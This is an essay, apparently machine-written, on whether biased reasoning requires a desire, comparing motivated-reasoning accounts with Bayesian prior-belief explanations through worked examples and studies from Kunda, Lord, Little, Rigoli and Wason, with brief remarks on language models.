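# Does biased reasoning need a desire? Cold explanations of motivated reasoning, in people and in trained models

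## What the dispute is about

People often reach the conclusion that suits them. One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward a conclusion because they want it. Since the 1970s, a rival explanation has been that people's existing beliefs and ordinary ways of weighing evidence lead them to the same conclusion, and that what they want plays no part.

A student revises for weeks, fails the exam, and decides that the exam was unfair. One explanation is that the student wants to be good at the subject and the result threatens that. So the student looks for faults in the exam, remembers an ambiguous question and a topic that the lectures barely covered, and stops looking once there is enough to blame. The student would not have complained about the same exam after passing it.

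The other explanation needs only an expectation. The student had good marks all year and expected to pass. When a result contradicts a well-supported expectation, it is reasonable to doubt the measurement. Someone whose bathroom scale shows twenty kilos less than yesterday will doubt the scale, even if they would love to have lost the weight.

The first telling is a hot explanation, in which a wish about the answer causes the bias. The second is a cold explanation, which uses only beliefs, expectations, memory, search and inference. The terms come from the psychologist Robert Abelson. The Association for Psychological Science's *From “Hot” and “Cold” Cognition to New Directions in Cognitive Science* traces them to his 1963 chapter on simulating "hot" cognition by computer, while the *Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences* credits earlier work by Abelson and Milton Rosenberg,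 from 1958. The contrast was originally between emotional and neutral thinking, but "hot" has a narrower sense here. A student who panics and misreads the mark sheet is thinking emotionally, but the mistake isn't hot in this sense because no wish about the answer caused it.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the cold explanation exact. In odds form it reads:

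posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Let the claim be "this exam was flawed", and suppose the student thinks that one exam in five is flawed, which gives prior odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a sound exam would fail someone this well prepared one time in ten, and a flawed exam half the time. Then, after the fail:

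1/4 × (0.5 / 0.1) = 5/4

That is a probability of about 56%, so the student now thinks the exam was probably flawed. A classmate who did no work has the same opinion of exams in general, but expects to fail a sound one eight times in ten and a flawed one nine times in ten. For the classmate the likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.8, and the probability that the exam was flawed creeps from 20% to 22%. Both students failed the same exam and only one of them blames it, yet nothing in the calculation stands for what either of them wants. (The numbers are invented, and everything depends on them. A student who thinks a sound exam would fail them once in a thousand tries will end up almost certain that the exam was at fault.)

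The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed an account along these lines in 1972. As *Attributing the causes of group performance* summarises it, people who expect to succeed attribute success to themselves and failure to outside factors, while people who expect to fail do the reverse. A simple hot explanation doesn't predict this reversal, because the lazy classmate has just as good a reason to blame the exam as the hard worker. Studying people who expect to fail should therefore help distinguish the two explanations, but this is difficult in practice. Students who badly want to do well have often worked hard and expect to do well, so the wish and the expectation often occur together. A defender of the hot explanation can also reply that the classmate would like to blame the exam but cannot find a decent excuse.

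### Kunda's reply to the critics

According to Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, early researchers assumed that people can believe things because they want to believe them. In the 1970s, critics reexamined the experiments, including studies of how people explain their own successes and failures, and found that they could reinterpret the results in purely cognitive terms. They argued that this explanation was more parsimonious, since psychologists already knew that expectations and prior beliefs shape inference and had no need to add wishes. By the 1980s, some theorists had concluded that experiments of this kind could not settle the matter, because someone could always construct either a cognitive or a motivational explanation of the results.

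Kunda thought the stalemate had lasted partly because researchers had neglected how a wish might change a belief. In her review, she conceded a good deal to the critics, including on a case very close to the exam case. She describes an experiment in which Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Holt told people that they had done well or badly on a test of social sensitivity, then showed them two studies of the test, one finding it valid and the other not. People with good scores judged the favourable study to be better conducted. Kunda grants that this need not involve a wish, because people who believe they have an ability are justified in doubting a test that indicates they lack it.

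But she thought other experiments were hard to explain this way, and she argued that parsimony favoured the motivational account. Once there is independent evidence that motives affect belief, a single motivational process can explain a wide range of findings, whereas the cold account requires a new assumption about prior beliefs for each one. Some of her independent evidence was physiological. People who have freely argued against their own opinion tend to shift toward what they said, and in one experiment a tranquilliser eliminated the shift, which is hard to explain if only inference is involved. Her argument is fair when applied to people, but because it relies on bodily evidence, it gives no reason to prefer a hot explanation for a reasoner without a body.

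Kunda's theory distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants one particular conclusion. Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgment to others. People then tend to think harder and show less of several familiar biases, though in one study those who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were thinking in a more complicated way. Kunda counts both goals as motivation, but only a directional goal makes an explanation hot, because it is a wish for a particular answer.

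On this theory, a directional goal biases reasoning because it influences what a person brings to mind. The student searches memory for beliefs that would support "the exam was unfair", and may combine them into new ones, such as a theory that timed exams penalise careful thinkers. The student also picks rules of inference that help. The student accepts the conclusion if the resulting case looks like it would persuade a dispassionate observer, and otherwise has to give it up, however welcome it was. The search feels objective because the student does not notice how much relevant knowledge it left out.

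Kunda's best evidence for the memory step comes from experiments she ran with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong. They led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them all to recall their own past behaviour. The group with reason to favour introversion recalled more introverted behaviour, and did so faster. But the effect was limited, since extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait the experimenters had praised.

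On the choice of rules, Kunda cites a study by Ginossar and Trope that used a well-known puzzle. A witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people must judge how likely that is. Most ignore the base rate, the share of cars that are green. People asked to answer as the green car company's lawyer did use the base rate, and they gave much lower estimates when it was low. Kunda admits that these "lawyers" may have searched harder for a good rule rather than for a convenient one. Playing a lawyer is also different from wanting the client to be innocent.

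Later evidence gives only weak support to the idea that preferences bias memory. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that a meta-analysis found better recall for information that fits people's preferences, but the effect was small and varied a lot between studies. More recent work suggests that selective memory often plays no prominent role. These findings weaken one of Kunda's proposed routes more than they weaken her general claim, since a wish could still affect how people judge the evidence in front of them.

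Near the end of her paper, Kunda raises the possibility that a wish only affects which question a person asks. The student asks "Was that exam unfair?" rather than "Did I misunderstand the course?", and then tests that hypothesis in the ordinary way. People tend to test a hypothesis by looking for cases where it predicts a "yes" (a positive test strategy), so a student with mixed memories of the exam will mostly recall the unfair parts. But an expectation could lead the student to ask the same question, and from that point on the two processes may be identical. Kunda noted that most of the reasoning would then happen without motivation driving it.

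She did not commit to this explanation. A wish might also lead people to keep asking one convenient question after another, or to search harder for support and suppress contrary evidence. She even considered the opposite possibility, that supposedly cold expectations are partly motivated, because giving up a long-held belief is unpleasant. She concluded that the evidence available at the time could not show whether motivation did anything beyond prompting the question.

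Kunda also left open what a wish is. By motivation she meant any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and she declined to take up "the thorny issue of just how such motives are represented". This matters little for people, since nobody doubts that students want to pass, but it is the main difficulty with a language model (a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions). Suppose a model's reasoning leans toward one answer. If a wish is any internal state that steers reasoning toward a particular conclusion, the model may well have one, and a hot explanation is available. If a wish requires something more, such as feeling, the same pattern with the same internal cause might have to count as cold. Kunda's theory doesn't establish which definition is right, and accounts of desire disagree.

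### Bias, irrationality and cause

Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether the student's reasoning is biased, whether it is irrational, and whether a wish caused it.

To call the reasoning biased, one needs some idea of what unbiased reasoning would have produced, and this is often missing. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that when researchers ask people to rate the strength of evidence on a scale, there is usually no correct rating to compare the answers with. Two groups that disagree cannot both be right, but one cannot tell from the disagreement alone which group is wrong, or by how much.

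People disagree about which standards make reasoning irrational. On one view, people's outlooks rest on experience and reasons, so it is sensible to expect flaws in evidence that contradicts them and to check it more carefully. People usually express this view with Bayes' rule. The opposing view is that the quality of a study doesn't depend on whether its reader likes the result. Its defenders add that a prior belief is only as good as the way someone came by it. Our student, for example, may have reasoned correctly from years of inflated marks. Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that experiments can show whether people follow Bayes' rule, but not whether they ought to.

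Reasoning can therefore be cold and still be irrational. Ignoring the base rate in the car puzzle is an error, and no wish is needed to explain it. A wish can also improve reasoning. Ginossar and Trope's "lawyers" had a reason to favour one answer, and it led them to use the base rate, which Bayes' rule requires and everyone else had overlooked. Bad reasoning alone is therefore not evidence that people want something. A Bayesian model that fits their answers does not rule out a wish either, since the wish may have affected which memories and questions went into the calculation.

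### What a study has to show

To call biased reasoning motivated, researchers have to show that a desire caused it. This is hard mainly because people already believe most of what they want to be true. A supporter of a policy, for example, both hopes and believes that it works. If they rate a study reporting its success highly, either the hope or the belief could be the reason. Hutmacher and colleagues, following Druckman and McGrath, call this the observational equivalence problem.

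Beyond finding the pattern, a study must therefore separate the directional goal from the prior belief, through its design or statistics, and show that the goal has its own effect. Hutmacher and colleagues warn against both accounts that are "too hot", which assume a wish without demonstrating it, and accounts that are "too cold", which leave wishes out from the start. They guess that most real cases involve both hot and cold processes.

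The choice of measure also matters. Someone who avoids unwelcome news looks motivated, but so does someone who reads it closely in order to rebut it. If both results count as evidence of a wish, neither is a good test. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore regard how people evaluate information as the clearest place to look.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto as a step in the right direction. Participants said whether they thought a policy was effective, which is a belief, and whether they supported it, which stands in for a wish. They then judged the methods of an invented study, and only some of them knew its results. Those who didn't know the results provide a rough benchmark, because the findings could not have swayed their judgments. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. But Hutmacher and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the two separately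 does not fully separate their effects, since people may support a policy because they think it works, or think it works because they support it.

Kunda had pointed to a stronger design, in which the experimenter randomly assigns which conclusion people want, without giving them information about the right answer. For example, the experimenter could show students a stranger's failed exam and draw lots to decide whether the stranger will be their teammate or opponent in a later contest. If the future teammates are readier to call the exam unfair, a difference in the two groups' prior beliefs is unlikely to explain it. The wish would have made a difference, but possibly only by determining which question the students asked themselves.

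## Mathematical models: how prior beliefs alone can produce one-sided updating

In 1979, in the best-known experiment in this dispute, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked people for their views on the death penalty, then showed them two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. They did not randomly assign what people wished to be true. According to Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, supporters of the death penalty thought the study that found a deterrent effect was better, and came away supporting the death penalty more strongly. Opponents preferred the other study and came away more opposed.

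Biased assimilation is rating the same evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes. Belief polarization is when people move further apart after seeing the same evidence, and biased assimilation is a natural explanation for it. Lord and colleagues had weaker evidence for polarization than for biased assimilation, because they measured polarization by asking people how their views had changed. Someone who has just criticized one study and readily accepted the other may feel surer than before, and say so, even though their opinion has hardly changed.

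Bardolph and Coulson instead measured students' opinions before and after they read arguments. They first asked 124 students at the University of California, San Diego, for their opinions on six issues, including abortion, animal testing and the death penalty. Each student then read and rated six short arguments on each of three issues. The arguments were all in favour on one issue, all against on another, and evenly split on the third.

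The ratings were biased. The more a student favoured a policy, the higher they rated arguments for it and the lower they rated arguments against it. Showing the two kinds together made no difference. But the students did not polarize. Those who read only one side's arguments moved toward that side, and those who read both stayed about where they were. These shifts did not depend on their initial opinions. Students also moved toward the arguments they rated highly, whether or not they had already agreed with the conclusion.

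Students' answers also generally drifted toward the middle, even on issues they had read nothing about. Some of this drift is probably noise, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. After allowing for this, students with strong convictions hardly moved, and those with weak convictions became more moderate.

Bardolph and Coulson regard their results as strong evidence that people update in a Bayesian way and as evidence against motivated reasoning. Their evidence against polarization is good, at least for students reading short arguments. Their evidence against motivated reasoning is weaker, because they assumed that a motivated reasoner would polarize. On Kunda's theory, a wish can bias a person's conclusion only as far as the person can build a case for it that looks fair. Someone could want to keep an opinion, underrate the arguments against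 it, and still be partly persuaded by the best of them.

### A source that may be unreliable

Bayes' rule can produce biased ratings without polarization if people are unsure how far to trust a source. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a family of models in which a person who hears a report revises both their belief about whether the claim is true and their belief about whether the source is reliable.

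Here is an example with invented numbers. Call the claim H. The source is reliable with probability 0.7. A reliable source reports the truth 90% of the time, and an unreliable one reports at random, so it is right half the time. The source reports "not H".

If H is true, this report is wrong. Either a reliable source made an error or an unreliable one happened to say it:

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22

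If H is false, the report is right, and its probability is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

The likelihood ratio for H is therefore 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28. A believer who gives H a probability of 0.9 has prior odds of 9 to 1, which fall to about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.72. A disbeliever who starts at 0.1 has prior odds of 1 to 9 and ends at 0.03.

Now for the source. The believer thinks that a reliable source would say "not H" only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while an unreliable one would say it half the time. The report therefore makes the source look unreliable, and the believer's trust drops:

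(0.7 × 0.18) / (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.46

The disbeliever expects a reliable source to say "not H" 82% of the time, so the same calculation raises the disbeliever's trust to 0.79.

| | Belief in H before | Belief in H after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Disbeliever | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Two people heard the same report from the same source, and one now thinks much less of the source than the other does. This is biased assimilation, though the calculation includes no desires. Both people moved toward "not H", and the gap between their beliefs shrank from 0.80 to 0.69, so they did not polarize.

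The death-penalty experiment used two studies with opposite results, so suppose that a second source, which everyone considers equally likely to be reliable, reports "H". The two reports cancel, and the believer returns to 0.9 and the disbeliever to 0.1. But the believer now gives the source that agrees with them a 0.76 probability of being reliable and the other source 0.37, while the disbeliever does the reverse. This looks a lot like what happened when Bardolph and Coulson's students read arguments on both sides, where the ratings were far apart but the opinions did not change.

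The example doesn't match Bardolph and Coulson's study exactly. It is about sources a person has to trust, such as researchers reporting data that the reader can't check. The students were rating arguments, which a person can in principle judge without trusting whoever made them. A person with good grounds to reject a conclusion can still reasonably suspect a flaw in an argument for it before finding one, but it is harder to calculate how much suspicion is reasonable.

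### Using the same doubt twice

According to Rigoli's summary, models of this kind also explain why people update less on evidence that contradicts their beliefs. People trust the source less, so they give its evidence less weight. In the example above, though, lower trust does not reduce the weight given to the evidence. The report multiplied both people's odds by 0.28, and the believer lost more percentage points than the disbeliever.

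A mistake can produce the extra resistance. Suppose the believer hears "not H", lowers their trust in the source to 0.46, and then reweighs the report as if 0.46 had been the right figure from the start. The likelihood ratio becomes about 0.46 instead of 0.28 (its closeness to the trust figure is a coincidence), and the believer's confidence in H ends at 0.81 rather than 0.72.

Although everyone should discount reports from poor sources, the original calculation already allowed for the possibility that the source was unreliable. The believer's trust fell only because the believer was confident of H, so using that lower trust to discount the report again treats the belief in H as evidence for H.

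With two opposing reports, the same mistake does produce polarization. If the believer assigns a trust of 0.46 to the report they disagree with and 0.79 to the one they agree with, the reports no longer cancel out. The believer's odds roughly double, raising their probability from 0.90 to 0.95, while a disbeliever who makes the same mistake goes from 0.10 to 0.05. Like the people in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment, both become more convinced by evidence that should not have changed their beliefs.

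This reasoning is irrational but still cold. Someone could make this mistake about a claim they would hate to be true, because the mistake favours whatever they already believe. It is unclear how often people make it. Bardolph and Coulson's students seem mostly to have avoided it, since reading both sides did not move their views further apart.

### When the same evidence should drive people apart

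If two people agree on the likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by the same number, so their beliefs must move in the same direction and polarization would be an error. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued that in less simple situations, the same evidence can rationally push people in opposite directions because its meaning depends on some further fact they disagree about.

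The two sources from the last example can supply the further fact. The believer and the disbeliever now hear them disagree about a new claim, B, on which both people are undecided at 0.5. The source that said "H" says "B", and the one that said "not H" says "not B". If a source that is reliable on one subject is also reliable on the other, the believer should give more weight to the source that supports B. In the full calculation, the believer ends up at 0.69 on B and the disbeliever at 0.31.

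They began in complete agreement about B, heard the same two reports about it, and now disagree. Neither has made a mistake, and neither has to care about B for this to happen. Using the lowered trust to weigh the reports about B was legitimate this time because neither person had yet taken those reports into account.

A prior belief about a source can even reverse the direction of updating. Someone who thinks a newspaper is usually wrong should become more confident of a claim when the paper denies it. Bardolph and Coulson allow for this when they say that, on a Bayesian account, people must move in the direction of the evidence unless they have reason to suspect its source.

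So polarization alone does not prove that people are irrational, let alone motivated. But the cold account also becomes harder to test, because a modeller who can choose people's background beliefs can explain almost any pattern. Kunda raised this kind of objection when she said that the cold account needs a new assumption for each result. To support this explanation of the death-penalty experiment, one would need to ask people beforehand what they thought of the researchers or the methods, and check that their answers predict which way their views move. It would also help to ask how they formed those opinions, because a desire to keep a conclusion may lead people to distrust a newspaper that challenges it.

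### Explaining the evidence away

A person can also accept that a report is accurate but deny that it means what it seems to mean. Kim, Park and Young, in *The Psychology of Motivated versus Rational Impression Updating* (2020), discuss a friend who takes money from a tip jar. An observer may decide that she was making change. Kim and colleagues call this an auxiliary hypothesis, a claim that accounts for awkward evidence while preserving the main belief. In a similar account from 2019, Samuel Gershman treats auxiliary hypotheses as part of ordinary Bayesian inference. The main belief and the auxiliary share the credit or blame for what happened, according to how probable each is.

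The sharing is easier to see with more invented numbers. Suppose an honest person takes money from the jar on 2% of visits, always to make change. A dishonest person makes change just as often, and steals on another 10% of visits. Seeing someone take money then divides the odds that the person is honest by six. An observer who was 98% sure that a friend was honest is now 89% sure, and thinks it 91% likely that she was making change. If the observer instead saw a stranger whom they had thought 70% likely to be honest, they now think it 28% likely that the stranger is honest and 40% likely that the stranger was making change.

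When the friend and the stranger do the same thing, the observer excuses the friend and suspects the stranger. The observer applies the same rule to both, even though a critic would call the result favouritism. The judgments differ because of what the observer already knew about the friend.

The excuse only partly protects the friend's reputation. If the observer sees the same thing on three separate occasions, the probability that the friend is honest drops to about 18%. A different auxiliary hypothesis could protect her for longer. If her job at the café includes emptying the jar, that explains every sighting. Researchers can look at how quickly people run out of excuses. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, this should depend on how plausible the excuses were to begin with, whereas someone determined to think well of a friend might keep finding new ones.

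Kim and colleagues make a prediction that better distinguishes the effect of strong expectations from that of a wish to think well of a friend. Strong expectations can clash with good news as well as bad, so people should also explain away a friend's behaviour when it is astonishingly generous. They should be readier to take a stranger's generosity at face value. A wish to think well of the friend would give them no reason to explain the generosity away.

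For most cases, though, Kim and colleagues think behaviour can't distinguish someone who has reasoned their way to an excuse from someone who has just ignored the evidence. They propose using brain scans, because certain brain regions are more active when people think about intentions. Working out why a friend might innocently take money means thinking about what she intended, so someone who dismisses the evidence should show less of this activity.

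That might separate thinking from not thinking, but the dispute is mostly about people who do think. Kunda's motivated reasoners work hard to construct excuses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a motivated person might reach a verdict first and look for the explanation afterwards, which would show up in the timing. Finding that pattern would be useful evidence, though a person with a strong prior belief might also reach a verdict quickly and work out the details later.

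### Why a charge of bias needs a calculation

In these examples, the believer who trusts an unwelcome source less looks biased but isn't, while the believer who uses the same doubt twice is making an error. The two would look much alike to an onlooker, since one ends at 0.72 and the other at 0.81. Intuition is therefore a poor way to tell which of them is wrong, and a calculation is needed.

Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, insist that researchers throughout the bias literature compare what people do with an explicit model of the best possible answer. They use this comparison to critically examine the evidence that people believe what they want to believe. They argue that it isn't enough to show that something occasionally goes wrong.

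Their example of how to do it properly is a series of experiments from the 1960s. Psychologists took two bags of poker chips, one with 60% red chips and 40% blue, the other with the proportions reversed. They drew chips from one of the bags and asked people how likely it was to be the mostly red one. Suppose the bags are equally likely at the start and the sample is eight red chips and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each blue chip divides them by 1.5, so the odds are 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1, and the right answer is 84%. People typically moved in the right direction but not far enough. A researcher who didn't know the right answer could easily have thought 70% was reasonable, or even too high.

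Hahn and Harris report that people often misjudged how informative the chips were, and that their answers fitted Bayes' rule better when researchers used people's own estimates in place of the true values. A person can therefore reason well from a mistaken idea of how informative the evidence is. A benchmark has to specify whether it uses the true likelihoods or the person's own, because a researcher who uses the true ones will count that person as biased.

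The death-penalty experiment had no benchmark of either sort. To calculate how far a supporter should have moved, researchers would need to know how likely the supporter thought each study's result was if the death penalty deters crime, and how likely if it doesn't. Some later work on politics sets a standard in advance. For instance, *Bayesian or biased?* compares people's final beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark.

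Hahn and Harris also complain that psychologists use "confirmation bias" too broadly, to cover where people look for evidence, what they remember and how they judge what they find. Each of these should be judged by a different standard. A person who looks in only one place may be saving effort, and can still judge fairly what turns up there. Biased assimilation is a claim about judgment, so testing it requires comparing how people rated the evidence with how they should have rated it.

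### Adding wishes to the model

Most of the mathematical models have come from cold theorists. Rigoli points out that theories of motivated reasoning are nearly always verbal, which makes their predictions vague, and he offers a mathematical one. In his model, a person first works out the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, and then chooses which one to believe according to what they expect to gain or lose by believing it. Both steps are unconscious.

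The second stage needs four values: those of accepting a claim if it is true and if it is false, and those of rejecting it in each case. The person weights these values by the probabilities and adopts the belief with the higher expected value. In one of Rigoli's examples, accepting that the climate is changing is worth 10 if that is right and 2 if it is wrong. From the evidence, the person unconsciously calculates that the probability of climate change is only 0.2, so accepting it has an expected value of 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If denying it has an expected value of 2, the person will sincerely believe in climate change despite the low probability. How confident they feel is given by the difference between the two expected values, 1.6.

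Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because so much is at stake if God exists. Rigoli suggests that people already form many beliefs this way without noticing.

A little algebra turns the model into a threshold. A person accepts the claim when the posterior odds in its favour exceed:

(value of rejecting it if false − value of accepting it if false) / (value of accepting it if true − value of rejecting it if true)

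Rigoli imagines two men, Jack and James, who have both said in the past that they believe in climate change. For Jack, being right is worth 5 and being wrong is worth 2, whichever side he takes. He believes in climate change if the odds that it is real are above (5 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 1, so he believes whatever is more likely. James has the same values but dislikes changing his mind, so he gets a bonus for continuing to believe in climate change, whether or not it is real. If the bonus is 1, his threshold is (5 − 3)/(6 − 2), or 1/2, and he keeps believing in climate change as long as its probability is above 1/3.

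An accuracy goal weakens this effect. If being right becomes worth an extra 100 to James, whichever side he takes, his threshold rises to 102/104 and he behaves almost exactly like Jack. The model is therefore consistent with Kunda's claim that people who want to be accurate show less bias.

The model also distinguishes wanting something to be true from wanting to believe it. Suppose someone would be happier in a world without climate change, whatever they believed. That happiness adds equally to the value of accepting and of rejecting the claim in that world, so it cancels out of the threshold and doesn't affect what they believe. Only a reason to hold the belief matters, such as winning friends' admiration or avoiding the harm of acting on a mistake.

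Rigoli cites a 2009 experiment by Harris and colleagues as evidence that the consequences of a wrong estimate matter. People read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some of the apples are deadly, and estimated how likely the child was to pick a poisonous one. Those who read that the father would listen to their estimate and could then put up a fence gave higher estimates than those who read that he could do nothing. An underestimate could lead to the child's death only if the father could act on it.

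Rigoli thinks that results like this may be the most compelling evidence that motivation affects belief. But people in the second group had a practical reason to name a high number, since it might get the fence built. Their private estimates may have been the same as everyone else's. The experiment is better evidence that the consequences of an error affect what people say than that they affect what people think.

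Prior beliefs alone can produce a backfire effect, where a message against someone's view strengthens it. For example, a person who thinks a newspaper is usually wrong may take its denial of a claim as confirmation. In Rigoli's model, the effect occurs because a person who hates the speaker is motivated not to agree. His further claim that only a model with motivation can explain the effect is too strong. He accepts that the evidence for backfire effects is mixed.

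### When the two models predict the same data

James accepts climate change when his posterior odds are above one half. If his prior odds are even, he accepts it whenever the likelihood ratio of the evidence is above one half. Someone with no bonus, who believes whatever is more likely, has the same threshold for the likelihood ratio if their prior odds are 2 to 1 in favour. The two will therefore believe the same thing whenever they see the same evidence.

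Their confidence won't be identical, because Rigoli measures confidence in units of value, and the bonus changes it slightly differently than a stronger prior does. But both people become more confident in climate change as the evidence gets stronger, and both switch from disbelief to belief at the same strength of evidence. To tell them apart by the remaining difference, a researcher would have to know exactly how people turn a feeling of confidence into a number on a questionnaire.

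The political scientist Andrew Little proved a more general result in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021). In his model, people care both about accuracy and about reaching a particular conclusion. Each has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no directional goal who would hold the same beliefs after any piece of evidence.

The simplest way to see how this can happen is to let a wish multiply a person's odds by a fixed number, w:

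posterior odds = w × prior odds × likelihood ratio

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so a person with a wish of strength w and a given prior is the same, as far as anyone can observe, as a person with no wish whose prior odds are w times higher. For example, if someone with even prior odds on H and a wish for H of strength 9 hears the unreliable source report "not H", they end up with the same figures as the believer: a belief in H of 0.72 and a trust in the source of 0.46.

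Trust changes along with belief because the two are connected. Little builds a theory on this connection in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*. What people think of a politician's performance depends on what they think of the newspapers that report on it, so a wish to think well of the politician will also distort their opinion of the newspapers. Researchers therefore can't solve the problem by also measuring opinions of the source.

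*Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models voters with directional goals. In the model, these goals lead voters with different preferences to hold different beliefs, and weaken the effect of a politician's performance on what voters believe. Voters who merely started with different, firmly held opinions would show both patterns too.

Little concludes that researchers cannot tell whether people have directional goals by comparing how those with different priors or party loyalties respond to information, even if they follow people over time or measure several beliefs at once. This weakens the case for hot explanations. Little also concludes that a Bayesian model's fit to people's answers is not meaningful evidence that they lack such goals, which weakens the case for cold explanations just as much. Bardolph and Coulson showed that their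 results were compatible with Bayesian updating, but if Little is right, people with directional goals could have produced the same results.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that analyse data. It recommends examining their intermediate steps, because Bayesian and motivated reasoning may lead to identical final answers.

### Where the models come apart

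Little's result assumes that the wish has a fixed strength and that nobody knows what the person's prior would have been without it. Experimenters can remove the need for the second assumption by randomly assigning which conclusion people want, the stronger design that Kunda pointed to. The first assumption can also fail. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), for example, preferences can distort how people perceive information before they use it to update. Such a person might give good news full weight and bad news half weight. After one report of each kind, they would be more optimistic than when they started, and no single prior can explain this if everyone knows how informative the reports were.

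In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler tests whether people's wishes affect how they judge news when it arrives. People first give their median guess for some quantity, a number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message saying either that the truth is above their guess or that it is below it, and judge whether the source is trustworthy.

In the example of the unreliable source, the believer's trust fell because the report was surprising. For someone whose belief in H is 0.5, neither report would be surprising, and their trust would stay at 0.7 either way. Thaler's design puts everyone in this position. A Bayesian would trust "above" and "below" messages equally, and so would people who make any of several common errors, such as clinging to their priors or updating too little. If people gave their real median and still put more trust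 in the message they would like to be true, prior beliefs can't explain the difference.

A positive result on this test is evidence of a wish, but a negative result only rules out a wish that affects how people judge the messages. If a wish has already shifted someone's median but doesn't affect that judgment, they will trust both messages equally, as a Bayesian would.

Thaler's messages are also unlike most of what people read. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information, so they used the order in which people receive it. Under Bayes' rule, order doesn't change the final belief, because multiplying by two likelihood ratios gives the same answer in either order. But if one piece of information gives a person a reason to want a certain conclusion, it can affect how they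 treat the rest only if they learn it first.

Little and Nunnari found no such effect when they told people which party supported a proposal, but did when they randomly assigned people to argue for or against it. When people learned their side only after reading the information, the proposal's assigned supporters were about 7% likelier than its assigned opponents to say that it would get their vote. When they learned their side first, the difference was nearly 12%. Memory can also produce order effects without any desire, since people tend to remember what comes first and last, and Little and Nunnari accept that no design can exclude every such explanation. Someone who knows which side they will argue also has a good reason to look for useful material while reading, even if they do not care who is right.

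## Experiments where people have no stake in the answer

Little's result means that researchers can't tell a fixed wish from a stronger prior just by comparing people's answers. But they can study people who have no wish about the answer. Hardly anyone cares whether a rule about numbers is "add two" or "go up", or whether a stranger is an introvert. If people reason one-sidedly even about these things, one-sided reasoning doesn't require a wish.

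### Guessing a rule about numbers

The best-known experiment of this kind is the 2-4-6 task. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for each choice, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on.

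The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students began with something more specific, as this 19-year-old did:

| Sets she tried | Wason's answer | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | All fit | Start with any number and add two each time |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | Both fit | The middle number is the average of the other two |
| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Both fit | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount |
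| 12 8 4 | Does not fit | Add the same number each time |
| 1 4 9 | Fits | Any three numbers in order of size |

Her first four sets fit both "goes up by two" and "goes up", so she could not tell from Wason's "yes" which rule was right. Testing a set that broke her own rule, such as 2 4 7, would have exposed the mistake at once. Her next three rules were nearly the same rule in different words. Wason thought students who did this had changed the description without changing the idea, and he compared them to someone who blames a failed spell on having mispronounced it.

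Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. One never announced a rule, and the other 22 announced a wrong one. Fifteen of those 22 had not tried any set that conflicted with any of their reasons, and 18 of the 22 announced a rule that included the idea behind their first set. But they thought they were testing their ideas. One student chose 16 18 20 "to test the theory that it is simply a progression of two".

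Participants wanted to solve the puzzle, which is an accuracy goal, but they may also have become attached to their own guesses, which would be a small directional goal. A later version of the task makes it less likely that this attachment caused their errors. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes how Ryan Tweney and colleagues called every increasing set "DAX" and every other set "MED", instead of telling people whether a set fit the rule. People did much better, apparently because they now thought of two rules and looked for examples of each.

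The new labels gave people no obvious reason to be less attached to a guess. The simpler explanation is that people look for examples of whatever they have in mind, and the labels gave them something else to look for. A defender of the hot explanation could still reply that "no" is discouraging and "MED" is not, and Wason himself thought that good reasoners need to put up with disappointment.

### When looking for a "yes" works

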